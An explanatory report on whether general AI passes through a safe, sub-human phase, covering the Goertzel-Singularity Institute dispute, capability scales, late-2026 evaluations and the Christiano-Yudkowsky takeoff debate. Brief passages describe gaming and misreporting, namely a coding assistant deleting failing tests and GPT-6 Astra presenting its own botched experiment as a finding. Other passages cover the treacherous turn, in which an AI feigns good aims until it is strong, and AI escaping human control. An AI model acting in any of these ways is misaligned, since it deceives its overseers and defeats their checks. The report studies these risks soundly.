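# Whether there is a safe period of artificial general intelligence below human level

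## The claim and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. A system that can learn chess from a rulebook, draft a letter and find the mistake in a spreadsheet could qualify, even if it does each of these worse than an office clerk. In this report, the term AGI refers to the range of tasks a system can learn and perform, and does not imply that it performs them as well as people do.

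There may be a period, here called the sub-human phase, in which general AI systems exist but are less able than people by some stated measure. Some researchers place a good deal of hope in this phase. They expect it to last for years, with systems too weak to escape human control. They think people could study these systems by ordinary experiment and learn how to make AI safe before a mistake becomes fatal. Others expect the phase to be short, dangerous in itself, or a poor guide to the stronger systems that follow.

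Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans in nearly every field. A single such system would argue better than the best trial lawyer and design drugs that no chemist would have found. Takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes years or more, while a hard or fast takeoff takes minutes to months. For example, a takeoff would be fast if a system matched a competent engineer in March and was far better than every living expert by May.

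Most accounts of a hard takeoff rest on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI improves AI and the improved AI makes the next improvement. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of such loops, uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly. The term covers cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where AI does all of it, whether growth runs away or fizzles out. By that definition the loop has already started, because AI helps programmers write the code for its successors. It is still an open question whether AI below human level can drive the loop fast enough that people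 lose the power to stop it.

Speed would matter less if AI systems reliably had good aims, but they can be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. In a small example, a coding assistant deletes the tests that a broken program fails instead of fixing the program. If a superintelligence had the same kind of fault, people might be unable to correct it.

### Goertzel's case for building early systems

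*The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010) is the clearest early statement of the hopeful view. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who has spent most of his career trying to build AGI. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a small research organisation concerned with the risks of building it. The institute had helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, in 2008, and for a time he held the title of Director of Research at the institute. He wrote the essay because its admirers had repeatedly commented on his blog that creating AGI without a proof of its safety was about the same as killing everyone.

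He used the name "Scary Idea" for their view that anyone who moves toward advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" will very probably bring about the end of the human race. He could find no written argument for this, so he assembled one with four claims from conversations and scattered posts. The first is that a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. The second is that human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with a rough copy of them would soon drift into something with little respect for the original. The third is that once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely and people will have little hope of stopping it. The fourth is that a hard takeoff from any system without provable friendliness would very likely produce one that does not respect humans' right to exist.

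Goertzel thought the first of these reasonably plausible but irrelevant, because nobody proposes to build a random mind. He considered human values fairly robust. He had no strong sense of the odds in the fourth, and expected to get one from experiments on early systems.

The claim about a safe phase depends on his answer to the third ingredient. He wrote that a hard takeoff is possible but very unlikely until some system has "very obviously demonstrated" that its general intelligence matches a very clever person's, and that the path to that level will be somewhat gradual. He needs both points because a sudden jump from toddler to genius level would leave little time before AI became dangerous, while a takeoff that could begin at any level would make even a gradual path dangerous. In a comment that readers shared at the time, he argued that even the first human-level AGIs will fail to raise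 their own intelligence massively because they will not be smart enough.

From this he drew a four-step programme. Researchers first build some early-stage AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters, or robot maids and butlers. They then study the systems' ethics and cognition empirically. Next, they combine the data with conceptual work to form a solid theory of AGI intelligence and ethics. Finally, humanity decides collectively what to do next, knowing far more than anyone did in 2010. It might create a superhuman AI capable of a hard takeoff, pause because of the risks, or build what he called an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the species and keep dangerous technologies in check.

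The toddler comparison also applied to a real project. In a later exchange, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel discussed OpenCog, which he said was then about half implemented. He said that if its design was right, the finished system would be a kind of childlike idiot savant, and people would have to teach it about the world much as parents teach children.

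He preferred experiment partly because he doubted that safety could be proved in advance. A proof would apply to an idealised mathematical computer, while scientists keep revising the physics that governs real machines. Nobody knows how to turn the everyday notion of "safe" into a goal precise enough for a theorem. He also strongly suspected that any system reaching high general intelligence with realistic computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. His own candidate for a provably safe design, GOLEM, needed far too much computation to build. If he was right, requiring proof first would amount to a ban, and researchers could learn only from early systems.

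### The reply from the institute's side

Goertzel called his four ingredients a paraphrase, and the institute's own publication that year is milder. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) placed the danger at the first AI with "humanlike AI research abilities", which might reach superintelligence faster than researchers and policy-makers could develop adequate safety measures. They did not claim that a toddler-like system might bootstrap itself to superintelligence. They acknowledged that improvement might slow, since the easiest improvements come first and later ones may be harder, but they still expected it to be rapid. They argued that by the time someone writes the right software, there may be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it, and that humans may be the least intelligent species capable of building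 a technological civilisation, since they were the first able to do so.

In their written positions, the two sides were closer than their quarrel suggests. Both placed the trigger somewhere near human ability, but they differed over which ability. An AI that was excellent at AI research and hopeless at nearly everything else would meet the institute's condition but not Goertzel's, because it would not obviously have shown the general intelligence of a clever person. They also differed over what people could learn beforehand. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that unsafe AIs might imitate benevolence until they became powerful, so a broad range of designs could look safe at first. Yet they also wrote that learning how to reduce the risks would get easier as advanced AI came nearer, which agrees with much of Goertzel's position.

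The institute's sympathisers often went further than its papers, and feared that an early system might improve itself before anyone understood it. A thread about the essay headed *Ben Goertzel* (2010) on LessWrong, an online forum close to the institute, contains a fair sample of the argument. One commenter was reasonably confident that a self-sustaining intelligence explosion is impossible until AI is well past the human maximum. Others argued that programs nearly always have bugs in the parts nobody has specifically tested, and that in a self-improving AGI those parts may include whatever is supposed to stop it from killing everyone. When someone suggested that the machine could fix its own bugs, the reply was that it would not try to fix a bug in its goals.

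Elsewhere on the forum, a commenter responded to the toddler comparison by pointing out that toddlers turn themselves into adults, and do so with biological brains. Another participant replied that growing up is not the relevant kind of self-modification, which requires understanding the basic architecture of one's own mind and deliberately improving it. No toddler or adult does that. The reply is correct about humans, but it supports Goertzel less than it seems to, because the same participant added that an AGI would have source code far easier to understand than a brain, and would probably be better than people at redesigning code. Human development is a weak guide here in either direction, because a system can resemble a toddler on some measures and still far exceed any adult at redesigning its own code, which is the ability that matters here.

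Both sides relied largely on judgement. When Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, discussed the essay with Goertzel in 2012, he conceded that the Scary Idea was a commonly held view there and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. Goertzel said he would probably follow his own intuition over somebody else's if the two conflicted. His essay likewise offers no derivation for its "very unlikely". The same hope appears in a later forum proposal, *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely*, which predicts a multi-year period when AGIs would be too weak to improve themselves explosively and researchers could contain and study them.

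### Six premises

People often defend or attack the idea of a safe sub-human phase as if it were a single prediction. It is really six.

1. *Weaker general systems come first.* AI becomes general while it is still below people, instead of arriving at their level or above it.
2. *They stay weaker for years.* The phase lasts long enough for several rounds of building, testing and rethinking.
3. *Takeoff cannot start from them.* No system below human level can begin a takeoff that people are unable to stop, or enable someone else to begin one.
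4. *Researchers can study them safely, and their faults show.* The experiments cause no catastrophe, and a system with bad aims gives itself away instead of cooperating until it is strong, a pattern that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the treacherous turn.
5. *What researchers learn holds for stronger systems.* A method that works on the artificial toddler still works on its far more capable descendants.
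6. *People can prolong the phase if they need more time.* Developers and governments can hold AI below the dangerous level for a while, in the kind of pause for which Bostrom has made a case.

Goertzel argued explicitly for the gradual path and for the third premise. He mostly took the fourth and fifth for granted, as consequences of proceeding in the usual manner of science. He was ambivalent about the sixth. The last step of his programme lists a pause among the options, but he insists at the end of the same essay that the human race will not voluntarily halt technological progress, which would mean that a pause was never really an option.

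The premises can fail separately, as Goertzel's later views illustrate. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), he wrote that his position had largely the same upshot as in 2010. In 2026 he told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that he expected human-level AGI around 2029 and a massive increase in capability within six to twelve months of it. He also said that "subhuman AI could kill everybody", and gave the example of buggy code with access to a military's weapons. These views are consistent, because takeoff may have to wait for human-level AI, as the third premise requires, while weaker systems are still dangerous enough to make the fourth false. In 2010 he was already more worried about malicious people using early AGIs for mass destruction than about takeoff.

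The failure of one premise can cause another to fail. If a takeoff can start from below human level, the phase may end long before its expected date, and the second premise fails along with the third. A fast loop of self-improvement would also make each new release a bigger jump on the last, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists as one danger that society would then lose its chance to learn from the ill effects of AIs of intermediate power. In other cases, one premise can make up for another. A phase that would naturally last one year might be as useful as a five-year one if people can prolong it.

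The length of the phase therefore settles rather little by itself, though most of the argument is about it. Suppose it lasts twenty years, and the systems behave well under study throughout, but for reasons that will stop applying once they are stronger. Researchers would have two decades of reassuring results and a false belief. They would arguably be worse off than if they had learned nothing, because they would be readier to go ahead. Now suppose the phase lasts one year, but faults show up plainly and a decisive experiment takes two weeks. Researchers could run twenty such experiments in forty weeks, each building on the one before, whereas a decade would not be enough if each took a year.

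## What counts as below human level

Nobody can say when the sub-human phase starts or ends without choosing which human ability to compare AI with. Goertzel used general intelligence, the Singularity Institute used skill at AI research, and other writers have proposed several more measures.

### The scales

J. Storrs Hall, in *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, named the stages of AI after Greek prepositions. He used "hypohuman" for AI that is less capable than people and under their rule. His one worry about this stage was "human idiots putting their AI idiots in charge". Diahuman AI is passing through the range of human ability. Hall avoided "human-equivalent" because chess programs had already passed the top of that range, while programs that read and wrote had yet to enter it. Epihuman AI is just above any individual in ability. He pictured it as the ten smartest people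 you know, each copied a hundred times and all willing to work on one project. Hyperhuman AI is a thousand epihuman AIs in one tightly integrated mind, with output comparable to that of the whole human race. His other two terms, parahuman (built to work alongside people) and allohuman (unlike people in its senses and motives), describe kinds of AI and can apply at any level.

Systems in Hall's lowest stage are both weak and obedient, and much of the hope for a safe phase also relies on this combination. But a weak system may still do things its operators did not want.

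Alignment researchers also grade AI in each domain separately, relative to the people who build or operate it. Computer chess provides an example of each grade, with a date.

| Grade | What it means | Computer chess |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing its operators cannot do | 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, with some surprising moves | 1986, against a master |
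| Par-human | Wins some games and loses others | 1991, a home computer against a strong amateur |
| High-human | Plays as well as exceptionally good people | Just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its play | Around 2016 |

Chess programs took twenty years to go from infrahuman to superhuman, and about ten more to reach the point where a human partner was no help. Even in chess, a program's grade depends on which humans it is compared with. The home computer of 1991 was par-human against a strong amateur, but a master would still have called it infrahuman. The two lowest grades, strictly infrahuman and infrahuman, also differ in predictability, which matters for safety. A strictly infrahuman system cannot surprise its operators with any tactic. An infrahuman system can, although its overall results will not surprise them, so a system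 weaker than people is not necessarily predictable.

*Four Phases of AGI*, an essay for policy-makers, sorts general AI systems into four levels of capability. Below-human AGI is capable across many tasks but below human level on average, and the essay gives the chatbots of its day as examples. Human-level AGI can do a wide range of the valuable tasks people normally do, though not necessarily all of them. Moderately superhuman AGI consistently does things that no known human could have done. Superintelligent AGI would beat humanity in a global struggle for power.

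The first level is defined by an average, the second by a range of tasks, the third by astonishment, and the fourth by the outcome of a war, so one system can fit two levels at once. A model that solves a problem no mathematician could solve, but can't be trusted with a week of ordinary office work, fits the third description better than the second. Assuming that investment continued at the rates of the time, the essay tentatively dates below-human AGI from GPT-3's release in 2020 to 2025, human-level AGI from 2025 to 2028, and moderately superhuman AGI from 2028 to 2035.

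*Levels of AGI*, an earlier scale published in 2023 by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is now mostly of historical interest. *Four Phases of AGI* describes that scale as quite similar to its own, except that the earlier one might split the human level into "Competent" and "Expert".

### Four measures

Underneath these scales are at least four different measures, and they can give different answers about the same machine.

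The most common definition of "below human level" uses average ability. Suppose a competent person scores 100 at recalling facts and 100 at judging which facts matter, while an AI system scores 400 at recall and 50 at judgement. With equal weights, the system averages 225, more than twice the human score. If recall counts for only a tenth of the total, the average is 0.1 × 400 + 0.9 × 50 = 85, and the system is below human level. The system is above human level whenever recall counts for more than one seventh of the total, and no fact about the system determines which weight is right.

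The second measure is the system's lowest score among the abilities a task requires. If the task needs judgement, our imaginary system scores 50, however good its recall becomes. This measure predicts results much better than the average does for work in which one bad decision spoils everything that follows.

A third approach is to judge AI by whether it can replace a worker, rather than by its abilities. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) made this precise for whole sectors of the economy. Y is a sector's output when people and AI work together, A is its output with AI alone, and H is its output with people alone. AI reaches adequacy when A first rises above zero, meaning that AI can keep the sector running, however poorly, without people. It reaches parity when A overtakes H, meaning that the sector would lose more output by giving up its AI than by giving up its people.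 It reaches supremacy when A exceeds Y, meaning that people's involvement reduces output.

Farming shows how adequacy differs from usefulness. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall by 100% without people, because no one would operate the tractors. In a sense, machines do most of the work on a modern farm, but they still have not reached even the first milestone.

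The fourth measure, ability to do AI research, applies the same test to a single sector. It deserves separate treatment because this sector builds the next AI. Cotra defines full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress, or A > 0.75Y. The figure is arbitrary, as she says. She adds that when the milestone may be only a few years away, a change of definition can easily double or triple a forecast.

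### The models of late 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, remained unproved until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model, Claude. Linford (2026), in *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker*, reports that Alpöge posted the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that the code compiled within hours. A draft in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at a hundred pages a day.

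One mathematician, Alpöge, working with Claude, outdid everything the profession had managed without it at proving theorems. This doesn't show how much Claude could have done without him. In the terms of the chess table, Claude may be superhuman at mathematics but not efficient, because a human partner may still contribute something.

An AI can lead other AIs in mathematics and still trail them in a related field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at writing software.

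*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which came out the same week as the Riemann proof, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Epoch graded the output by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also ranked their own output above better human work.

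In an October round of the same project, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

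The percentages are easy to misread. A score is the share of items that the output satisfied on a rubric for human employees, and only 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. October's leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, counted that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The models may also have collected their points on the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating so small an allowance of text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. (It would be risky to read the two rounds as a rise from 65% to 82% in a month, since the tasks need not have been the same.)

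Before the October round, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task once AI can do it, the models will fail every remaining task, however much of the job AI already does. So although the study is good evidence that no model can replace an Epoch employee, it is weak evidence about how much of that employee's old workload is left.

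Whether a model is below human level also depends on which person it is compared with. Epoch's researchers are probably better at research than most office workers, so a model could be worse than them and still better than the average graduate. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models now win over 90% of runs of the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* at base difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model wins 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. AI is therefore plainly below the level of top players at this game, but probably well above that of a beginner.

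A model's average score can be much higher than a score that penalises weak areas. A reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues pointed out that GPT-5, an older model from 2025, averaged about 57% on a battery covering ten cognitive domains, but roughly 24% when the same answers were scored under a rule that penalises uneven performance.

In autumn 2026, AI's performance in AI research was closer to its performance on work at Epoch's office than to its performance in mathematics. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported on models that tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human-authored paper. The best attempt had achieved 15% of the human technique's gains.

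### Speed and numbers

The comparison so far has been between one system and one person, but AI companies run many copies of a model at once, at speeds no person can match. Together, the copies may outperform a person who is more capable than any one of them.

Hall built this into his epihuman stage. Using Moore's law, the steady growth in the computing power that a given sum buys, he estimated that ten years after the first human-level learning AI, the same software on equally expensive machines would run a thousand times as fast as a person thinks. It could read a book in a second and produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. He thought such an AI could not take over the world or even an established industry, though it could probably improve itself about as fast as the AI researchers of his day were improving AI. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an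 upper bound of nearly 2 billion on the number of AI agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models.

Hall's thousand workers, however, were all very bright. Whether many copies of a weaker worker can match a strong one depends on the task. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a certain proof on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 99% at 459 attempts. Making that many attempts only helps if somebody can tell a correct proof from the hundreds of failed ones. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can do this with little compute.

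No existing tool checks a research plan the way Lean checks a proof. If a model prefers its own poor draft to a better human one, as the models did in Hong's study, more drafts will only give it more poor drafts to choose from. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so their attempts are far from independent. These problems probably explain part of the gap between the Riemann proof and the rejected charts. They also mean that running more copies raises the collective ability of AI very unevenly, and most where a machine can check the answer.

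### Whether the phase has begun

If "below human level" means worse than people at every ability, general AI has never been below human level. Even early chatbots could draw on more facts than any person could.

The phase may be over if we judge AI by its average ability. *Four Phases of AGI* dates its end to 2025, and anyone who gives heavy weight to mathematics and breadth of knowledge has a decent case for agreeing. When GPT-6 Astra launched, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman of OpenAI thinks AGI has arrived. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, was slightly more cautious about Claude Fable 5.2, calling it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

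If AI is judged by its weakest necessary ability, the phase is still under way for most skilled work. It is also still under way if the test is replacing a worker, at least at Epoch, though it has ended for some single tasks, such as the basic chart. It is probably still under way for AI research. In April 2026 Cotra thought that progress would stop within weeks if AI agents replaced all human AI researchers, though she would not have been totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy.

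Others, including the researcher Steven Byrnes, think the phase of AGI below human level has not begun, because current models are not AGI at all. On that view, the models of 2026 are not an early version of dangerous AGI, and studying them is not yet studying AGI.

This report uses AGI to mean AI with a wide range of abilities. If such AI is below human level when it can't replace a skilled worker, then the period of AGI below human level began several years ago and is continuing. This definition of "below human level" seems the most useful for questions of safety, because it depends on what AI can do without people. It is still a choice, and a definition based on averages would not be factually wrong.

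### Whether human level is a threshold at all

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) criticize the idea of "human-level intelligence" itself, not only the choice of measure. They call it a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, as happened with chess. It is vague because nobody knows how to weigh one collection of strengths and weaknesses against another. Someone could list every type of task, assign weights, add a penalty for serious incompetence and compute an intelligence score of 3.56, but equally plausible weights would give a very different score. It is arguably unprincipled because it treats one species' talents as the standard. They note that apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at some human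 skills, such as spelling.

They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and success with some doesn't guarantee success with others, so they see no way to reduce intelligence to one number without arbitrary choices. Human intelligence is "familiar" to us, while AI is "strange" and combines superhuman insight with absurd errors, sometimes within a single domain. They expect AI to acquire broad abilities without ever being humanlike overall. If they are right, it makes no sense to wait for AI to draw level with people before taking the danger seriously, because that will not happen.

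They also argue that a single bizarre failure or a single triumph does not show whether a system has general intelligence. GPT-6 Astra's botched experiment is therefore poor evidence that the model is unintelligent, and the Riemann proof is poor evidence that Claude could run a company.

This argument seems mostly right, but it proves less than it might appear to. The choice of weights matters only when the system and people are each better at something. Every weighting ranks a system below people if it is worse at everything and above them if it is better at everything, so superintelligence is still a fairly clear idea. The argument applies to the wide range between those extremes, where any sub-human phase of general AI has to be.

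A defender of the safe period can reply that the claim requires general systems to remain for some time below the thresholds for particular dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research without people or breaking into well-defended computers. It doesn't require a single definition of human level. Each threshold concerns one kind of outcome, so experiments can help determine whether a system has reached it without anyone deciding how much a skill like spelling counts toward human level.

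This reply preserves the idea of a threshold, but it makes the word "sub-human" much less reassuring, because a system can cross a dangerous threshold while it is still below people in many other ways. In Epoch's October tests, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with well-defined office tasks. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that one such model, GLM 5.3, had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The attacks cost about $1,000 each.

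A machine that lacks a human skill may still achieve the outcome people need that skill for. The first chess programs to beat the world's best players very likely had worse intuition than their opponents, and won because they searched many more positions. Go programs that could beat any professional had a blind spot that amateurs could exploit once they knew about it. Before those matches, a sensible observer might have said that a champion must have good intuition or must lack such blind spots. "Weakest necessary ability" is therefore a reliable measure only when the machine needs the ability, and people mostly know which abilities humans need.

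So it is better to test directly whether the attack works or the research gets done. This is fairly practical for hacking but not for AI research, where the full test would be to remove the human researchers and see whether progress continued. Cotra points out that no company would bother to hand its research to AI that could only just manage it, so AI could reach that level without anyone noticing.

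## Whether weaker versions of AGI come first

Weaker general systems have already come first by the definition adopted above, so the first premise is literally true. That isn't enough to support the hope for a safe period, because researchers want to study weak versions of the AI that will eventually be dangerous. They already have weak versions if that AI is a stronger language model, but they may have none if it is something else.

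### Christiano's argument

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known argument that weaker versions will come first in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Since many people are trying to build powerful AI, somebody will probably build the slightly worse version first. That version would bring nearly the same economic growth and military strength, so incredibly powerful AI would arrive in a world that lesser AI had already transformed.

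The prospect of profit leads someone to build the weaker version first. Suppose a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could only transform the world, because its owner would earn enormous profits for those six months. The argument assumes a crowded industry, which will probably sell the intermediate version as soon as anyone will pay for it. A lone inventor might skip that version by luck or choice.

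Christiano also proposed a test under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% growth a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

A takeoff can pass this test and still feel very sudden, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows with simple arithmetic. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, its output triples every year, and human output stays at 100. The figures are then as follows.

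| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output nearly doubles over the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would take it past double, so this takeoff counts as slow. Yet AI adds only about 2% to the economy in year 1, and four years later the economy doubles in twelve months.

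World history mostly fits Christiano's pattern. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found two exceptions, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and another most likely between 10,000 and 4,000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are little better than guesses. Still, farming and the first cities spread during roughly these periods, and people often compare advanced AI with changes of that size.

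The test measures AI's effect on the economy, not whether weak general AI exists. Regulators and cautious companies could keep a capable system out of most industries for years, so a failed test would not show that the first premise was false. Christiano was also less certain of a slow takeoff than his reputation suggests. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

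### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay at length in writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, expected world output to grow at about its usual rate until an AI killed everyone. He mainly objected to Christiano's assumption that a precursor with most of the technology would have a good part of the impact, which he thought was often false. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers' prototypes did not fly at a fifth of the speed of their first aeroplane. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, added rather little to earlier AI techniques but still broke the trend in Go.

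Yudkowsky's most important example was the chimpanzee, which has nearly all of the brain machinery that humans have but only a tiny fraction of our ability to develop technology. Christiano had anticipated this, arguing that evolution did not select chimps for usefulness and that an ability can change abruptly when nothing selects for it. Companies will select AI for usefulness from the start, so he expected its usefulness to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that this only explains why AI might develop differently. A fairly small change to a brain that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals produced one that could design nuclear plants, so AI researchers might come across a similar change.

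Both points seem right. Christiano's answer makes the comparison with chimps poor evidence that AI's abilities will jump, but it gives no reason to think that they won't.

They also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky thought the interval between the two might be a month. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in design can determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away, because the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If the average is 0.999, the number of neutrons falls to about 0.005% of its starting value after ten thousand generations, but if it is 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold.

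Christiano answered that, at some point, AI will make people and AI together twice as good at advancing AI. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He argued that AI should overtake people as the main source of progress when it is about as fast as they are, and saw no reason for this to happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. Similarly, if one system could take off in a day, then years earlier there would have been another that could take off in a month, and it would have taken off first.

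He agreed that individual projects often make sudden gains, but doubted that the best system in a well-funded field would, because the leading teams have already found the easy improvements. He attributed AlphaGo's jump to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had been setting the record, and even that jump equaled only a few years of progress. He expected spending on AI research to reach trillions of dollars before anything like a takeoff. He said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

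Christiano had argued that developers would make AI general as early as possible because generality is so useful, and that the first general systems would therefore be weaker than people. Yudkowsky conceded that this was "very plausibly true", but denied that it showed how quickly danger would follow. He argued that once a weak general system produced an exciting result, its developers might give it a hundred times as much computing power, and that nothing guaranteed it would then take five years to become dangerous.

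Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to settle the matter with a bet but had trouble finding one. Christiano expected the revenue of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant at the time, to start below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. Coding assistants have since improved step by step into agents that write much of their users' code, which is roughly what Christiano described. This is only modest evidence for Christiano's view, because Yudkowsky's allowed almost anything to happen before AI ended the world.

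Some developers now base their plans on Christiano's view. Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AGI safety openly relies on an assumption of "approximate continuity", meaning that general abilities will not leap ahead while inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. Progress could still be fast in calendar time, since the inputs could themselves rise quickly. The company also assumes that developers will keep building AI in broadly the present way, which the most thorough critic of the gradual view disputes.

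### A brain in a basement

In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, predicts that the dangerous AI will be what he calls brain-like AGI, not a language model. He expects it to go from obscurity to superintelligence so fast that people will have very little time to study it.

Byrnes cites the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as evidence that such a system is possible. He regards the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in a rather small genome. Humans also invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers have yet to discover and that language models lack.

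He thinks today's developers make up for the missing core with huge amounts of computing power and engineering, and that an AI with the core would need far less of both. He guesses that a human-level system could run on something like one consumer graphics card, and that training it from scratch would take a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest language models of 2022.

Byrnes estimates that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, at most what fifteen people could do in two years. The forecast scenario AI 2027 puts the figure for the same gap in the millions. In calendar time Byrnes expects 0 to 2 years, and at the low end a single training run might cross that gap within a week. This doesn't require recursive self-improvement. Once somebody has a human-level system, they can speed it up and run a million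 cooperating copies, which he would already call superintelligence.

Byrnes expects language models, but not the other kind of AI, to have a long middle stage because the two learn differently. A language model trains by predicting the next word of human text, and its prediction is also its output. If people usually write a certain thing in a certain situation, the model writes it too, so it picks up a great deal of human competence early on. Byrnes thinks existing human knowledge then acts as a natural limit, and it is unclear how to make the model much better beyond that point. Language models would therefore stay near human level for a long time, and they are convenient to study at that level.

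People do not learn by this sort of imitation. Someone who hears a remark they can't follow will usually ask what it meant rather than repeat it. Children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical sign language to copy invented one, whereas a language model trained without grammatical text would not produce grammar.

A brain-like system would likewise have to learn from scratch. Byrnes argues that any obstacle that could stop it short of superintelligence would have stopped it much earlier, before it could use language or do intellectual work that anyone would notice. He compares it with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go purely by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get the program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it far above every human.

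On this view, weaker versions of the dangerous AI would still exist, but hardly anyone would recognise them. Byrnes expects the field to look like probabilistic programming does today, a niche that has some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses but that most AI researchers ignore. Language models add to the neglect, because a new kind of AI will attract little money or attention until it can do something they can't. In an interview in early 2026, he compared language models to aeroplanes and the new kind of AI to rockets. A better heat tile brings working rockets closer but doesn't improve aeroplanes, and people who judge research by whether it improves language models will likewise dismiss work that advances the new kind of AI.

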